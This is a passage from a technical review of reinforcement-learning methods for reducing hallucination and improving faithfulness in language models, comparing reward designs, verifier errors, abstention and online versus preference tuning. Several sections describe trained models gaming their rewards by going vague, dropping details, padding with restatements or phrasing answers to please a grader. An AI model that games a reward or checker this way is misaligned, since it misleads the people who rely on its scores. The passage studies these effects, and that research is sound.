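| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6 | 36.9% | 72.4% | 15.3% |

Training with the truth score alone produced the most accurate model but by far the least useful one. Training with the checklist alone barely changed accuracy. Combining the two kept the untrained model's recall and raised its precision by nearly 12 points on LongWiki. The combination also improved Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions. On LongFact, its recall (out of 64 claims) rose from 41.2% to 68.6% and its precision from 78.8% to 80.8%.

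Li and colleagues also trained a distilled reasoning model with three different rewards, which helps show how much of this depends on the model's own knowledge. They compared $F_1$ scores, which combine precision and recall. On LongFact, a FActScore reward gave 50.4, FActScore plus a reward for the number of claims gave 68.5, and KLCF gave 69.2. On Factory, the scores were 18.4, 24.7 and 24.2. KLCF had a clearer lead on LongWiki, with 65.1 against 61.0 for FActScore with the claim count. Most of the improvement over FActScore alone, which rewards only precision, thus came from rewarding the number of claims in some form, and KLCF's checklist added a little more on two of the three sets.

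The checklist contains only facts that the pre-trained model stated in eight attempts and that Wikipedia supports, so it doesn't reward correct facts outside that set. The truth score comes from a fixed learned model, which again creates the risk that the policy drifts into text the reward model misjudges. Li and colleagues accept that the method can't teach new facts, since its purpose is to get the model to state reliably what it already learned.

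### Verifier errors and cost

Random errors by a verifier mostly slow training down. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of true claims and wrongly accepts 10% of false ones. An answer in which 50% of the claims are true then scores 50% on average, and one in which 80% are true scores 74%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 24, but the better answer still tends to get the higher advantage. Systematic errors are worse, because if a verifier accepts vague claims more readily than specific ones, training steadily pushes the model towards vagueness.

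A binary reward is more sensitive to false alarms. If a verifier wrongly flags a contradiction in 1% of true claims, a faultless answer with forty claims fails 33% of the time, and one with five claims fails 5% of the time. The verifier's mistakes therefore further encourage short answers. These figures assume that each true claim has the same independent chance of being flagged, which may not hold, especially when the verifier reads the whole answer at once.

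The pipeline can also go wrong when it extracts claims, before it checks them. Baichuan's team first used GPT-5 to extract claims, found it too slow for training and replaced it with an 8B model trained to imitate it. Dou and colleagues report that the small model recovered 72.8% of the claims GPT-5 found, and that 45.6% of its own claims had no match in GPT-5's list. Some of the unmatched claims may be valid ones that GPT-5 missed. But the model being trained is not penalized for a false statement that the extractor misses. An extractor four times the size recovered only 73.0%, so a larger model would not have solved this.

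Baichuan's system also saves time by reusing old verdicts. Sampled answers to the same medical question share many claims, so the system stores each verdict and reuses it for later claims with the same or similar wording. About 80% of claims eventually matched a stored verdict, and outside searches fell by about 85%. The team acknowledges that the system can treat two claims as equivalent when they differ only in a drug's dosage, which is a serious error to miss in a medical answer. They went back to GPT-5 and live searches for the final evaluation.

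Using a different checker for the final test helps show whether a model's gains are specific to the checker it trained with. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with Llama-3.3-70B as the verifier and tested with VeriScore's original models. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with Qwen3-32B and tested with two OpenAI models. Both tests still relied on automatic claim extraction and retrieved web text, so they could miss the same errors as the training reward. Li and colleagues used the same copy of Wikipedia to prepare their rewards and to grade the biographies. Human checks are the best safeguard. One such check showed how far automatic scoring had overstated Tian and colleagues' gain on medical questions.

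Training can't continue until the rewards arrive, which limits how thoroughly a verifier can check an answer. To make VeriScore fast enough, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sent all the sentences of an answer to the claim extractor together, ran all the web searches at the same time and checked all the claims in parallel. Binary RAR skips claim extraction and reads eight 512-token passages of evidence in one pass. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that it processes answers two to four times as fast as their VeriScore reward.

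When calls ran in parallel, the KLCF team measured 2.0 seconds per answer for its own reward, 10.6 for FActScore and 10.9 for VeriScore. VeriScore used about 334,000 input tokens per answer, and KLCF used about 1,500. Over a full training step, computing rewards took 127 seconds with KLCF and 1,056 with FActScore. Preparing KLCF's checklists and reward model took 20 hours, but the faster steps would make up for that after about 78 steps of a training run that lasted roughly 400.

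## Rewards for staying faithful to a supplied text

Faithfulness is easier to reward than factuality because the evidence is already in the prompt when a model is asked to summarize an article or answer from a document. Any claim the supplied text doesn't support counts as unfaithful, even if it is true.

### Difficult cases

Many statements have only partial support. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) includes a summary that says a company's operating profits fell "for the second year in a row". The source article reports a recent fall and a warning from the year before, so the sentence is mostly right. A single verdict per sentence can't show partial support, which is also a problem in fact-checking.

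Answers also draw inferences that the text doesn't state. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, asked two models what Greeks say when they break plates. The untrained model replied that the answer wasn't in the passages. The model trained for faithfulness cited a sitcom character who shouts "Opa!" after breaking plates, and suggested that Greeks might say this too. Si and colleagues mark the second answer as better, but a strict verifier could reject it because one sitcom character is weak evidence about Greeks.

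The hardest case is a text that contradicts what the model learned in pre-training. Suppose a passage states that Super Mario originated in South Korea, and the question asks for his country of origin. The model samples four answers, three of them "Japan" and one "South Korea". Under GRPO, the advantages depend on whether the reward checks the passage or the world:

| Sampled answer | Reward for matching the passage | Reward for matching the world |
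|---|---|---|
| Japan (three times) | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| South Korea | 1.73 | −1.73 |

The two rewards push the model in opposite directions. The most helpful answer for most readers would be "The passage gives South Korea, but Super Mario comes from Japan", but an exact-match rule would mark it wrong in both columns. If the verifier is a language model, it may also accept "Japan" because of its own pre-training, without finding it in the passage.

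Knowing more doesn't ensure that a model stays faithful to a supplied text. Si and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions in one test correctly from memory, but when the prompt included a passage supporting a different answer, it followed the passage only 47.5% of the time.

### Summaries scored by an entailment model

A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text should also accept the statement. Researchers had already built classifiers for this task when Roit and colleagues used one as a reward for summaries. Their reward for a summary $y$ of an article $x$ was

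$$R = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y) \;-\; \alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is the classifier's log probability for "entailed". The second is the usual KL penalty, with weight $\alpha$ and the supervised model as the reference. Computing the reward doesn't require a human-written summary.

This was an advantage on XSum, which consists of 200,000 BBC articles whose opening sentences serve as the target summaries. The opening sentence often contains details missing from the rest of the article, and earlier research had found that only 20% of the targets followed from the remaining text. SFT on these targets teaches a model to add details that aren't in its input, much as in Schulman's examples of targets outside a model's knowledge.

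| Training (11-billion-parameter model) | Entailed, by classifier | Supported, by human raters | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 |
| SFT on entailed targets only | 74.5% | 31.3% | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 |

The same classifier provided the reward and the scores in the first column, and its 94.7% is far too high. Human raters, who were told to reject a summary for any slight deviation, accepted 56.6%. But the gain over SFT was about the same on both measures (31 and 29 points), so the model had not merely learned to exploit the classifier. The raters also judged 78.0% of the summaries relevant, compared with 61.6% after SFT.

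To see what the model had learned, Roit and colleagues read 60 summaries, produced with $\alpha = 0.2$, whose verdict changed during training. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as a time or place. In 13, it had made a detail vaguer, for example by changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth". The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, went much further, cutting its summaries to half the length of the targets.

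Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as names, numbers and job titles. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish Ambassador, which was true according to Roit and colleagues but wasn't mentioned in the article. The classifier accepted most such additions, possibly because it had learned the same facts in training.

The gain carried over to news articles, though there was little room for improvement. When the model trained on Reddit posts summarized CNN and Daily Mail articles, 95.0% of its summaries were entailed, compared with 92.5% for SFT, again as judged by the classifier that gave the reward.

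### Short questions as training for long answers

Short questions about a passage have known answers to check against, unlike summaries. CANOE, a method developed by Si and colleagues, trains models on such questions and aims to make their long answers more faithful as well. The researchers took facts from Wikidata, such as "Super Mario, country of origin, Japan", and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question around each. Some questions required combining several facts. In half of the 10,000 examples, they replaced the true answer with a false one before GPT-4o wrote the passage, so that the model being trained couldn't earn the reward by answering from memory.

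Given a passage and a question, the model writes its reasoning, a long answer in full sentences, and a short answer of a few words. The reward is the sum of three scores, each 0 or 1. One score is 1 if the output follows the required format, and another is 1 if the short answer matches the answer key. For the third, the model receives the question again with its own long answer in place of the passage, and the score is 1 if the model then gives the right short answer.

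This tests whether the long answer contains the key fact, but not whether the passage supports the rest of that answer. "Super Mario originated in South Korea and first appeared in 1975" would score 1 even if the passage gave no date. Training still had to include the long answers. When Si and colleagues applied GRPO to the short answers alone, the model copied fragments of the text even when asked for a summary. GPT-4o rated the model's long answers 23.5, compared with 64.3 before training and 79.7 with the full method.

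The next table gives the percentage of long outputs in which a checking model found no unsupported statement. The model tested is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and CANOE's training data included none of the tasks in the table.

| Training | Summaries | Simplified texts | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| SFT on the synthetic short answers | 62.2 | 74.2 | 55.3 |
| DPO on faithful and unfaithful short answers | 65.2 | 78.2 | 59.1 |
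| CANOE | 74.4 | 84.4 | 64.9 |

The improvement carried over to long outputs. The checking model, MiniCheck, was not used in the reward, so this is better evidence than the classifier scores of Roit and colleagues. But the SFT and DPO models were trained only on short answers, so CANOE's lead may come from including long answers in training rather than from training online.

CANOE raised the average score over 11 tasks by 22.6 points, but this figure overstates the improvement. On one set of questions with accurate passages, the share of responses that matched the answer key exactly rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, while the share that contained the right answer rose from 59.3% to 84.9%. Much of the gain in exact matches came from learning to answer in a few words.

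ConFiQA, one of the tests with false passages, is also close to the training data, because Si and colleagues took their list of relations from ConFiQA's creators. FaithEval, a multiple-choice test with false passages, is a better check of transfer. On FaithEval, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 52.0% to 74.6%.

### Rewarding answers with no unsupported claims

Researchers at Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi checked the long answers directly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, selected 2,000 web texts of 32,000 to 80,000 characters and had a language model write a question about each. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, splits each answer into claims and compares them with the text. The reward is

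$$R = c - 0.2\,f - 0.2\,d$$

where $c$ is 1 if the text supports every claim and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is 1 for garbled or repetitive output. The density penalty $d$ is 0 for a comprehensive answer, 0.5 for one with some extra detail and 1 for one that does no more than answer the question.

They tested two models on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of questions about supplied documents.

| Model | Answers with every claim supported | Share of claims supported | Claims per answer |
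|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | 35.0% → 79.4% | 85.2% → 94.0% | 14.2 → 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.1% → 79.4% | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 |

Answers became more faithful but lost much of their content. Supported claims per answer fell from about 12 to 5 for MiMo-7B and from about 7 to 4 for Qwen3-4B.

The formula helps explain why the density penalty didn't prevent this. A minimal answer with full support scores 0.8. A comprehensive answer scores 1 if every claim passes and 0 if any claim fails, so on average it beats the minimal answer only if it passes more than 80% of the time. If it makes 14 claims, each needs about a 98.4% chance of passing.

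Wang, Yang and colleagues tried two other ways to preserve detail. In one, a judge compared each answer with the untrained model's and rewarded the more informative one. The number of claims barely rose, perhaps because the judge preferred short, accurate answers to long ones with many errors. In the other, the reward depended on how many claims an answer made relative to the untrained model's. Answers got longer, but they were the least accurate of the three versions.

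The judge that gave the reward also graded FACTS Grounding, so the 79.4% could be inflated, like the entailment scores on XSum. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search graded the biographies and LongFact, where the model has no document to work from. Claim accuracy rose there too, for example from 89.9% to 97.3% on LongFact for Qwen3-4B. These gains don't show that faithfulness training transfers to factuality, because the training mix also included trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory.

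The mix also included unanswerable mathematics problems. On short questions, a right answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so refusing had the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right was below 10%. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on unanswerable problems rose from 5.5% to 74.2%. In a separate run, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions.

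### Checking the reasoning as well

Wang, Yang and colleagues also tested whether the judge should check the chain of thought, the reasoning before the answer. Checking every claim in it helped on FACTS Grounding but hurt on LongFact, possibly because the judge treated tentative ideas as false claims even when the model later corrected them. It also took a lot of computation, so as a compromise they had the model summarize its reasoning and checked the summary. In the final results, MiMo-7B scored 79.4% on FACTS Grounding with this method and 82.3% when the judge ignored the reasoning. They conclude that rewarding the chain of thought yields diminishing returns for the computation it requires.

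Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* that small reasoning models do need such checks. They tested a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters on questions about news articles. Its answers were faithful 67.4% of the time, but only 6% of its chains of thought were free of unfaithful sentences.

To find out whether these errors matter when the answer is right, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the false steps, and the model being tested failed 59.5% of them. They had asked for misleading questions and kept the hardest of five candidates each time, so the result shows that false steps reveal exploitable misreadings, but not how often those misreadings cause errors in ordinary use.

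FaithRL uses a small hallucination detector, HHEM-2.1, to compare each sentence of the reasoning with the passage. If the final answer is right, a faithful sentence gets a reward of 1 and an unfaithful one gets −1. If the answer is wrong, the whole chain gets −1. These rewards resemble FSPO's step rewards for factuality. FaithRL also cuts the reasoning just before the first unfaithful sentence and has the model continue from there. The old and new versions share an opening, so any difference in their rewards must come from what follows the cut.

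Rewarding faithful sentences led to padding. When a model was asked which of two films had the older director, it kept restating who had directed each film, because every restatement agreed with the passage. Nie and colleagues therefore subtract a cumulative penalty of 0.2 from the reward each time a sentence closely repeats the same earlier one.

The table gives averages over five sets of questions with passages. The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer.

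| Model | Training | Faithful answers | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| | GRPO, answer reward only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| | FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| | GRPO, answer reward only | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| | FaithRL | 91.5% | 73.7 |

The GRPO baseline may have been at a disadvantage. Qwen3-1.7B's outputs averaged about 1,800 tokens during that training, close to the limit of 2,048, so many of them were probably cut off before reaching an answer.

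Most of FaithRL's gain in faithfulness seems to come from the resampling. With the sentence rewards but no resampling, 67.2% of the distilled model's answers were faithful, one percentage point more than the untrained model's. This fits the finding of Wang, Yang and colleagues that checking the reasoning adds little by itself.

The grader, Qwen3-32B, was a different model from the detector that gave the reward. Four of the five test sets were new to the trained model, but the task was the same as in training. The training also transferred somewhat to other tasks. On GSM8K mathematics problems, the distilled model's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 85.8% with FaithRL and to 79.2% with plain GRPO.

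### Rewarding coverage of the documents

A faithful answer can still leave out most of what the documents contain. RioRAG, which Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, presented at the language-processing conference ACL, rewards coverage instead. The training data are 10,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations, without the human answers. For each question the system retrieves web pages, extracts short facts from each page separately and merges them into a checklist. If $s$ is the share of the checklist that an answer covers and $\ell$ is the answer's length, the reward is $s$ up to a length $\ell_0$, and beyond that

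$$R = s\,\exp\!\left[-k\left(\frac{\ell-\ell_0}{\tau}\right)^{m}\right]$$

where $k$, $\tau$ and $m$ set how quickly the reward shrinks. Without this decay, the model wrote ever longer answers while the reward hardly changed.

The formula does not penalize false or unsupported claims, but hallucination on RAGChecker, a collection of ten question sets, still fell from 37.0% with a plain prompt to 20.9%. The rate with DPO was 27.8%. The length limit may explain the drop, since an invented sentence takes up space that a checklist fact could have filled. On LongFact, the share of expected facts that answers covered rose from 49.6% to 72.8%, compared with 62.8% for DPO.

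The RAGChecker results probably contain a copying error, because two baselines, a prompted and a fine-tuned version of the same method, have identical values on five of the eight measures, including hallucination.

Both tests take their questions from sources outside the training data, but the task is still to answer from retrieved pages. Wang, Ren and colleagues kept the RAGChecker measures out of training. The LongFact measure is closer to the reward, because both count how many expected facts an answer covers.

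### When the source is wrong

There is little evidence that training for faithfulness makes a model more accurate when it answers from memory. When Si and colleagues gave the FaithEval questions without passages, CANOE models did about as well as models without CANOE training. After FaithRL training, the distilled model's score on TruthfulQA rose from 34.6% to 39.7%, but the score reached 41.1% when Nie and colleagues trained the model to imitate a larger one instead. On HaluEval-QA, Nie and colleagues report a rise from 45.9% to 50.1%, which is chance level.

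If the source contains an error, a model trained to be faithful is more likely to repeat it. When given ConFiQA's false passages, Llama-3-8B-Instruct included the passage's false answer in 58.2% of its answers before CANOE training and 80.9% after. Si and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one for a user who asks about the plot of a novel or a price list newer than the model. But it makes answers worse for a user who wants a fact about the world and whose search returned an unreliable page. CANOE's reward gives no extra credit for pointing out a conflict between the passage and the model's existing knowledge. RioRAG has a similar weakness, because a false statement on a web page can become a checklist item that the model is rewarded for repeating. TruthRL, when used with retrieved documents, avoids this by comparing the answer with a reference answer, so copying an error from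 a document earns −1.

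## Whether the model knows more or claims less

A hallucination rate can fall because the model has learned new facts, retrieves stored facts more reliably, or leaves out claims it is unsure of. The published rate looks the same in all three cases, but a model that only leaves out claims gives its users no additional correct answers.

### How to tell the difference

Two extra measurements help distinguish between these explanations. In a forced-answer test, the prompt forbids "I don't know", so the model has to give its best guess. In a repeated-sampling test, the model answers each question many times, and a question counts as solved if any answer is right. The table uses invented numbers for 100 questions to show what each explanation predicts.

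| | Right / wrong / declined | Right when forced to answer | Right at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 / 60 / 10 | 32 | 60 |
| Leaves out doubtful answers | 28 / 22 / 50 | 32 | 60 |
| Retrieves stored facts better | 45 / 45 / 10 | 47 | 60 |
| Has learned new facts | 45 / 45 / 10 | 47 | 75 |

The model that leaves out doubtful answers has by far the lowest hallucination rate, but its forced score hasn't moved. The last two rows differ only under repeated sampling. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ on each try, it gives it at least once in $k$ tries with probability

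$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 256$, the chance of at least one correct answer is 92%, so a stored fact that the model hardly ever states will still usually turn up. A model can also pass the test by luck, since 256 guesses at someone's country of birth will often include the right one. Researchers therefore also test models on facts that did not occur in the training questions, which the model can't have learned during training.

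Reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach a model facts. A right/wrong reward shows whether the model's answer is correct but doesn't supply the right one, so the model can learn a new fact only if it happens to guess it.

### Selective silence

Chen, Asai and colleagues ran the forced-answer test on Qwen3-8B before and after training with Binary RAR. Accuracy rose from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The 4B version's accuracy stayed at 16.4% on PopQA and fell from 44.2% to 42.6% on GPQA. The changes are small and go in both directions, so the training seems to have left the models' knowledge roughly unchanged.

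Qwen3-8B became more selective about which questions it answered. When it was free to decline, the share of its answers that were right rose from 22% to 40% on PopQA and from 49% to 61% on GPQA. If it had declined PopQA questions at random, its right answers would have fallen from about 20% of all questions to 10%, but they fell only to 18%. It scored 20.6% when forced to answer every question, so it lost about one right answer for every twenty questions it declined.

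TruthRL shows a similar pattern in three of four comparisons. The table gives averages over four sets of questions, before and after training. The last column gives the accuracy of the variant that Wei and colleagues trained with a right/wrong reward.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with right/wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 32.1 → 31.0 | 53.1 → 20.5 | 14.8 → 48.5 | 36.7 |
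| Llama-3.1-8B, documents | 37.7 → 44.4 | 54.1 → 18.8 | 8.2 → 36.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7 → 18.6 | 61.4 → 12.9 | 15.9 → 68.5 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 38.6 → 37.6 | 46.5 → 14.6 | 14.9 → 47.8 | 47.9 |

Without documents, both models gave fewer right answers than before. The loss was small for Llama, but Qwen lost nearly a fifth of its right answers. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, Qwen's accuracy fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. Qwen was still selective about which questions it declined. Its average accuracy was 18.6%, whereas declining the same share of questions at random would have cut it to about 8.5%.

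The exception is Llama when given documents, which gained 6.7 points of accuracy. It could have become better at finding answers in the documents, so the gain is not evidence of better memory.

### Evidence for better recall

The variant with the right/wrong reward declined at most 2% of questions on average, so its scores are close to what a forced-answer test would give. They are higher than the untrained model's in all four rows, but some of this gain could come from answering more questions. Llama without documents had declined 14.8% of questions before training, and getting 31% of those right would explain its whole gain. Qwen would have needed to get 37% of its declined questions right, but it got only 27% right among the questions it had chosen to attempt, so answering more questions probably doesn't explain all of its gain.

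In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested memory more directly. They trained three models using GRPO with a right/wrong reward, gave them no documents, and told them to answer without reasoning first. They also removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
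| OLMo-2-7B | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Under repeated sampling on Natural Questions, the trained models solved as many questions in one or two tries as the untrained ones did in 16 or 32. Most of the gap had closed by 256 tries. This matches the pattern for better retrieval in the first table. The lack of any gain on SimpleQA is also consistent with better retrieval, because there is nothing for the reward to reinforce when a model almost never produces a right answer.

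Yang and colleagues also looked at test questions where the model's most likely answer before training was wrong. If the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 samples, training fixed about 52% of these errors. If it had never appeared, training still fixed 6–13%. Absence from 128 samples doesn't prove that the model lacks a fact, since an answer with a 1% chance of appearing in each sample will be absent from all 128 about 28% of the time.

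The most useful training questions were those that the untrained model never got right in 128 samples. Training on these alone gave 83% of the full gain, against 31% for an equal number of questions that the model usually got right. Schulman warned that supervised training on questions a model never gets right teaches it to make things up. Here the model learned only from its own answers, which may be why these questions helped.

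Part of the measured gain may come from how the trained models phrased their answers. The model that gave the rewards also graded the test. People who checked 200 of its verdicts agreed with 89% of them for answers given before training and 95% for answers given after. In every disagreement, the grader had rejected a right answer. Yang and colleagues reasonably take the rising agreement as evidence against reward hacking, but it also suggests that the trained models phrased right answers in ways the grader was more likely to accept. This could account for about six points of improvement, which would be most of the gain on PopQA and less than half of the gain on Natural Questions, though the sample is small.

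The effect of format is easier to see in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026). Ma and Hewitt trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0.5 for an answer that only contained the reference answer. Exact matches rose by 27 points, while a looser measure that accepts extra words around the answer rose by 10. The looser score also rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which the model had not trained on, so recall seems to have improved, but by much less than exact matching suggests.

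### Working through related facts

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, propose that reasoning models find facts by working through related ones. When asked what medical code 57.95 means, a reasoning model first recalled the chapter, then the range 57.0–57.99, and finally the procedure, replacing a urinary catheter. On multiple-choice questions about such codes, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% and the reasoning model R1 scored 77.8%. Prompting both models to work through the hierarchy raised V3's score to 71.7% and R1's to 79.2%. V3 had evidently stored many facts that it failed to give when asked directly.

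V3 and R1 differ in more than reinforcement learning, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-8B-Instruct. They searched a large text collection for PopQA facts and trained the model only on facts that never occurred there and that it got wrong. They then tested it on facts that occurred often in the collection but that it had also got wrong in three attempts. The test facts covered different types of relation from the training facts.

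| Training | Right on the test facts |
|---|---|
| SFT on the correct answers | 0.96% |
| SFT on the model's own right answers, collected once | 2.40% |
| The same, with new answers for every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO, answers collected once | 3.37% |
| GRPO, online | 10.1% |

The untrained model scored 0% because the researchers chose questions it had failed three times in a row. If it could answer a question correctly 10% of the time, it would still fail three attempts in a row 73% of the time, so a retest would probably have given a score above zero. The low scores of the SFT models suggest that this selection effect accounts for only a small part of the 10.1%. The trained model still failed to recall about nine in ten of the test facts.

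Fresh samples mattered most in this experiment, and GRPO's use of wrong answers added almost nothing. But Yang and colleagues found that repeatedly fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on fresh correct answers brought it to 27.0% on Natural Questions, well short of the 34.1% it reached with GRPO.

The evidence that recall improves is stronger than the evidence that it improves because the model works through related facts to reach the answer. Yang and colleagues improved recall without having the model write out any reasoning. Ma and Hewitt found that their trained model often named the right answer earlier in its reasoning, without exploring more related facts.

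Reasoning before answering seems to help with retrieval, regardless of how the model learned to reason. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reasoning recovers 40–65% of the facts that recent reasoning models have stored but don't recall directly, and only 5–15% of facts they haven't stored. But Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that when a model invents facts in its reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be false, which is a reason to check the reasoning steps.

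### Changing what is stored

A developer can also intervene earlier. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, continue the pre-training of base models, which have had no later training, to strengthen their hold on rare facts. They argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. If the training text mentions brand A's red shoes 1,000 times as often as brand B's blue ones, the model may simply learn that shoes are red. Their method collects the model's most frequent answers to each type of question and uses the wrong ones as rejected answers. Training then lowers

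$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{NTP}}$$

where the first term favors the true answer over the popular false one, and the second is the ordinary next-token loss on the true answer. Despite its name, PretrainRL is therefore preference tuning combined with supervised training, and it uses no online reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues considered online rewards too inefficient for the number of facts involved.

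The accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base on PopQA rose from 16.3% to 48.6%. The next-token loss alone gave 38.5%, and DPO alone lowered accuracy to 13.1%. DPO can lower accuracy because it acts only on the gap between the two answers.

The model also stored more facts. The share of questions with the right answer among its 50 most likely candidates rose from 37% to 75%. But the training data appear to have included all of the roughly 12,500 PopQA questions, repeated three times, and Liu and colleagues (Findings of ACL 2026) also tested the model on PopQA. The result shows that the model memorized much of what it was taught, but gives no reason to expect fewer errors about anything else.

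Kaplan and colleagues showed that memorizing new facts can also damage a model's knowledge of similar old ones. A general benchmark may not reveal this damage. After PretrainRL, the 4B model's score on MMLU hardly changed (52.4% to 52.0%), but its score on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8% to 66.1%. Liu and colleagues describe the overall decline as not noticeable, which seems to understate the drop on BBH.

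### When silence helps the user

Whether a user is better off with a doubtful answer or no answer depends on how they would use it. Someone trying to remember a film's title can check a guess in seconds, so a model that declines at 40% confidence is less useful to them than one that guesses. Someone who asks for a drug dose and acts on the reply without checking it is better off if the model declines.

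Wei and colleagues allow for this by giving abstentions an adjustable weight in their truthfulness score. Let $h$ be the harm of an abstention as a fraction of the harm of a wrong answer. On CRAG with documents, the Llama model trained with TruthRL scores $37.2 - 24.0h$, and the one trained with the right/wrong reward scores $20.8 - 0.2h$. The right/wrong model scores higher only if $h$ is above about 0.7. Few users would find "I don't know" that harmful, except where a wrong guess hardly matters to them.

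Omissions from long answers are harder to judge because the reader can't see them. A user who is told "I don't know" can look elsewhere. A list of drug interactions that leaves out a doubtful one looks complete, and the reader may conclude that the two drugs are safe together, even though every statement listed is true. Leaving a doubtful date out of a biography does much less harm. In the biographies from the Binary RAR model, nearly all the lost claims were unsupported, so readers lost little. For the list of interactions, it would be better to include the doubtful item and mark it as uncertain. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that their trained models sometimes do this in long answers, although their reward scores it no higher than leaving the item out.

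## How online reinforcement learning compares with preference tuning

Preference tuning and online reinforcement learning can use the same fact checker to score answers. The main difference is that online training keeps sampling new answers from the current model. Three papers on hallucination compare the two directly, and an online method had the lowest hallucination rate in each. But the online method usually had a better reward too, so the gap overstates the effect of online training alone.

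### Why fresh answers might help

Suppose a model is asked who developed the first practical telephone. It answers "Bell" 30% of the time, "Edison" 50%, "Marconi" 10% and other wrong names 10%. A developer trains it with DPO on a pair in which "Bell" is the preferred answer and "Edison" the rejected one. The model might then answer "Bell" 35% of the time, "Edison" 5%, "Marconi" 50% and other wrong names 10%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.578, but the error rate has fallen only from 70% to 65%. No pair includes "Marconi", so the training data can't correct the new error. An online method would sample "Marconi" in about half of the model's next answers and make it less likely.

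Labels that record what a model knows go out of date in the same way, whereas GRPO's groups keep the estimate current.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how recent the model that generates the training answers needs to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated that model to the latest version. They call the schedules between fully offline and fully online "semi-online". The models in the mathematics column were trained on problems with known answers, and those in the AlpacaEval column on ordinary user requests scored by a reward model. The AlpacaEval win rates come from a GPT-4 judge.

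| Training | Model writing the answers updated | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

In mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating every step. GRPO did no better than online DPO on either test, though one of the two judges scored it higher on another test of user requests. The freshness of the answers therefore seems to matter more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. The experiment by Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues on recalling stored facts also suggests this, since SFT on fresh correct answers did almost as well as GRPO. However, Lanchantin and colleagues did not measure hallucination, and a method that raises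 a general quality score more may not make answers more accurate.

### Forgetting

Online training may also do less damage to a model's other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with SFT and GRPO, varying the settings for each method, to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. GRPO left the other scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics. The GRPO runs had no explicit KL penalty, so such a penalty can't explain the difference.

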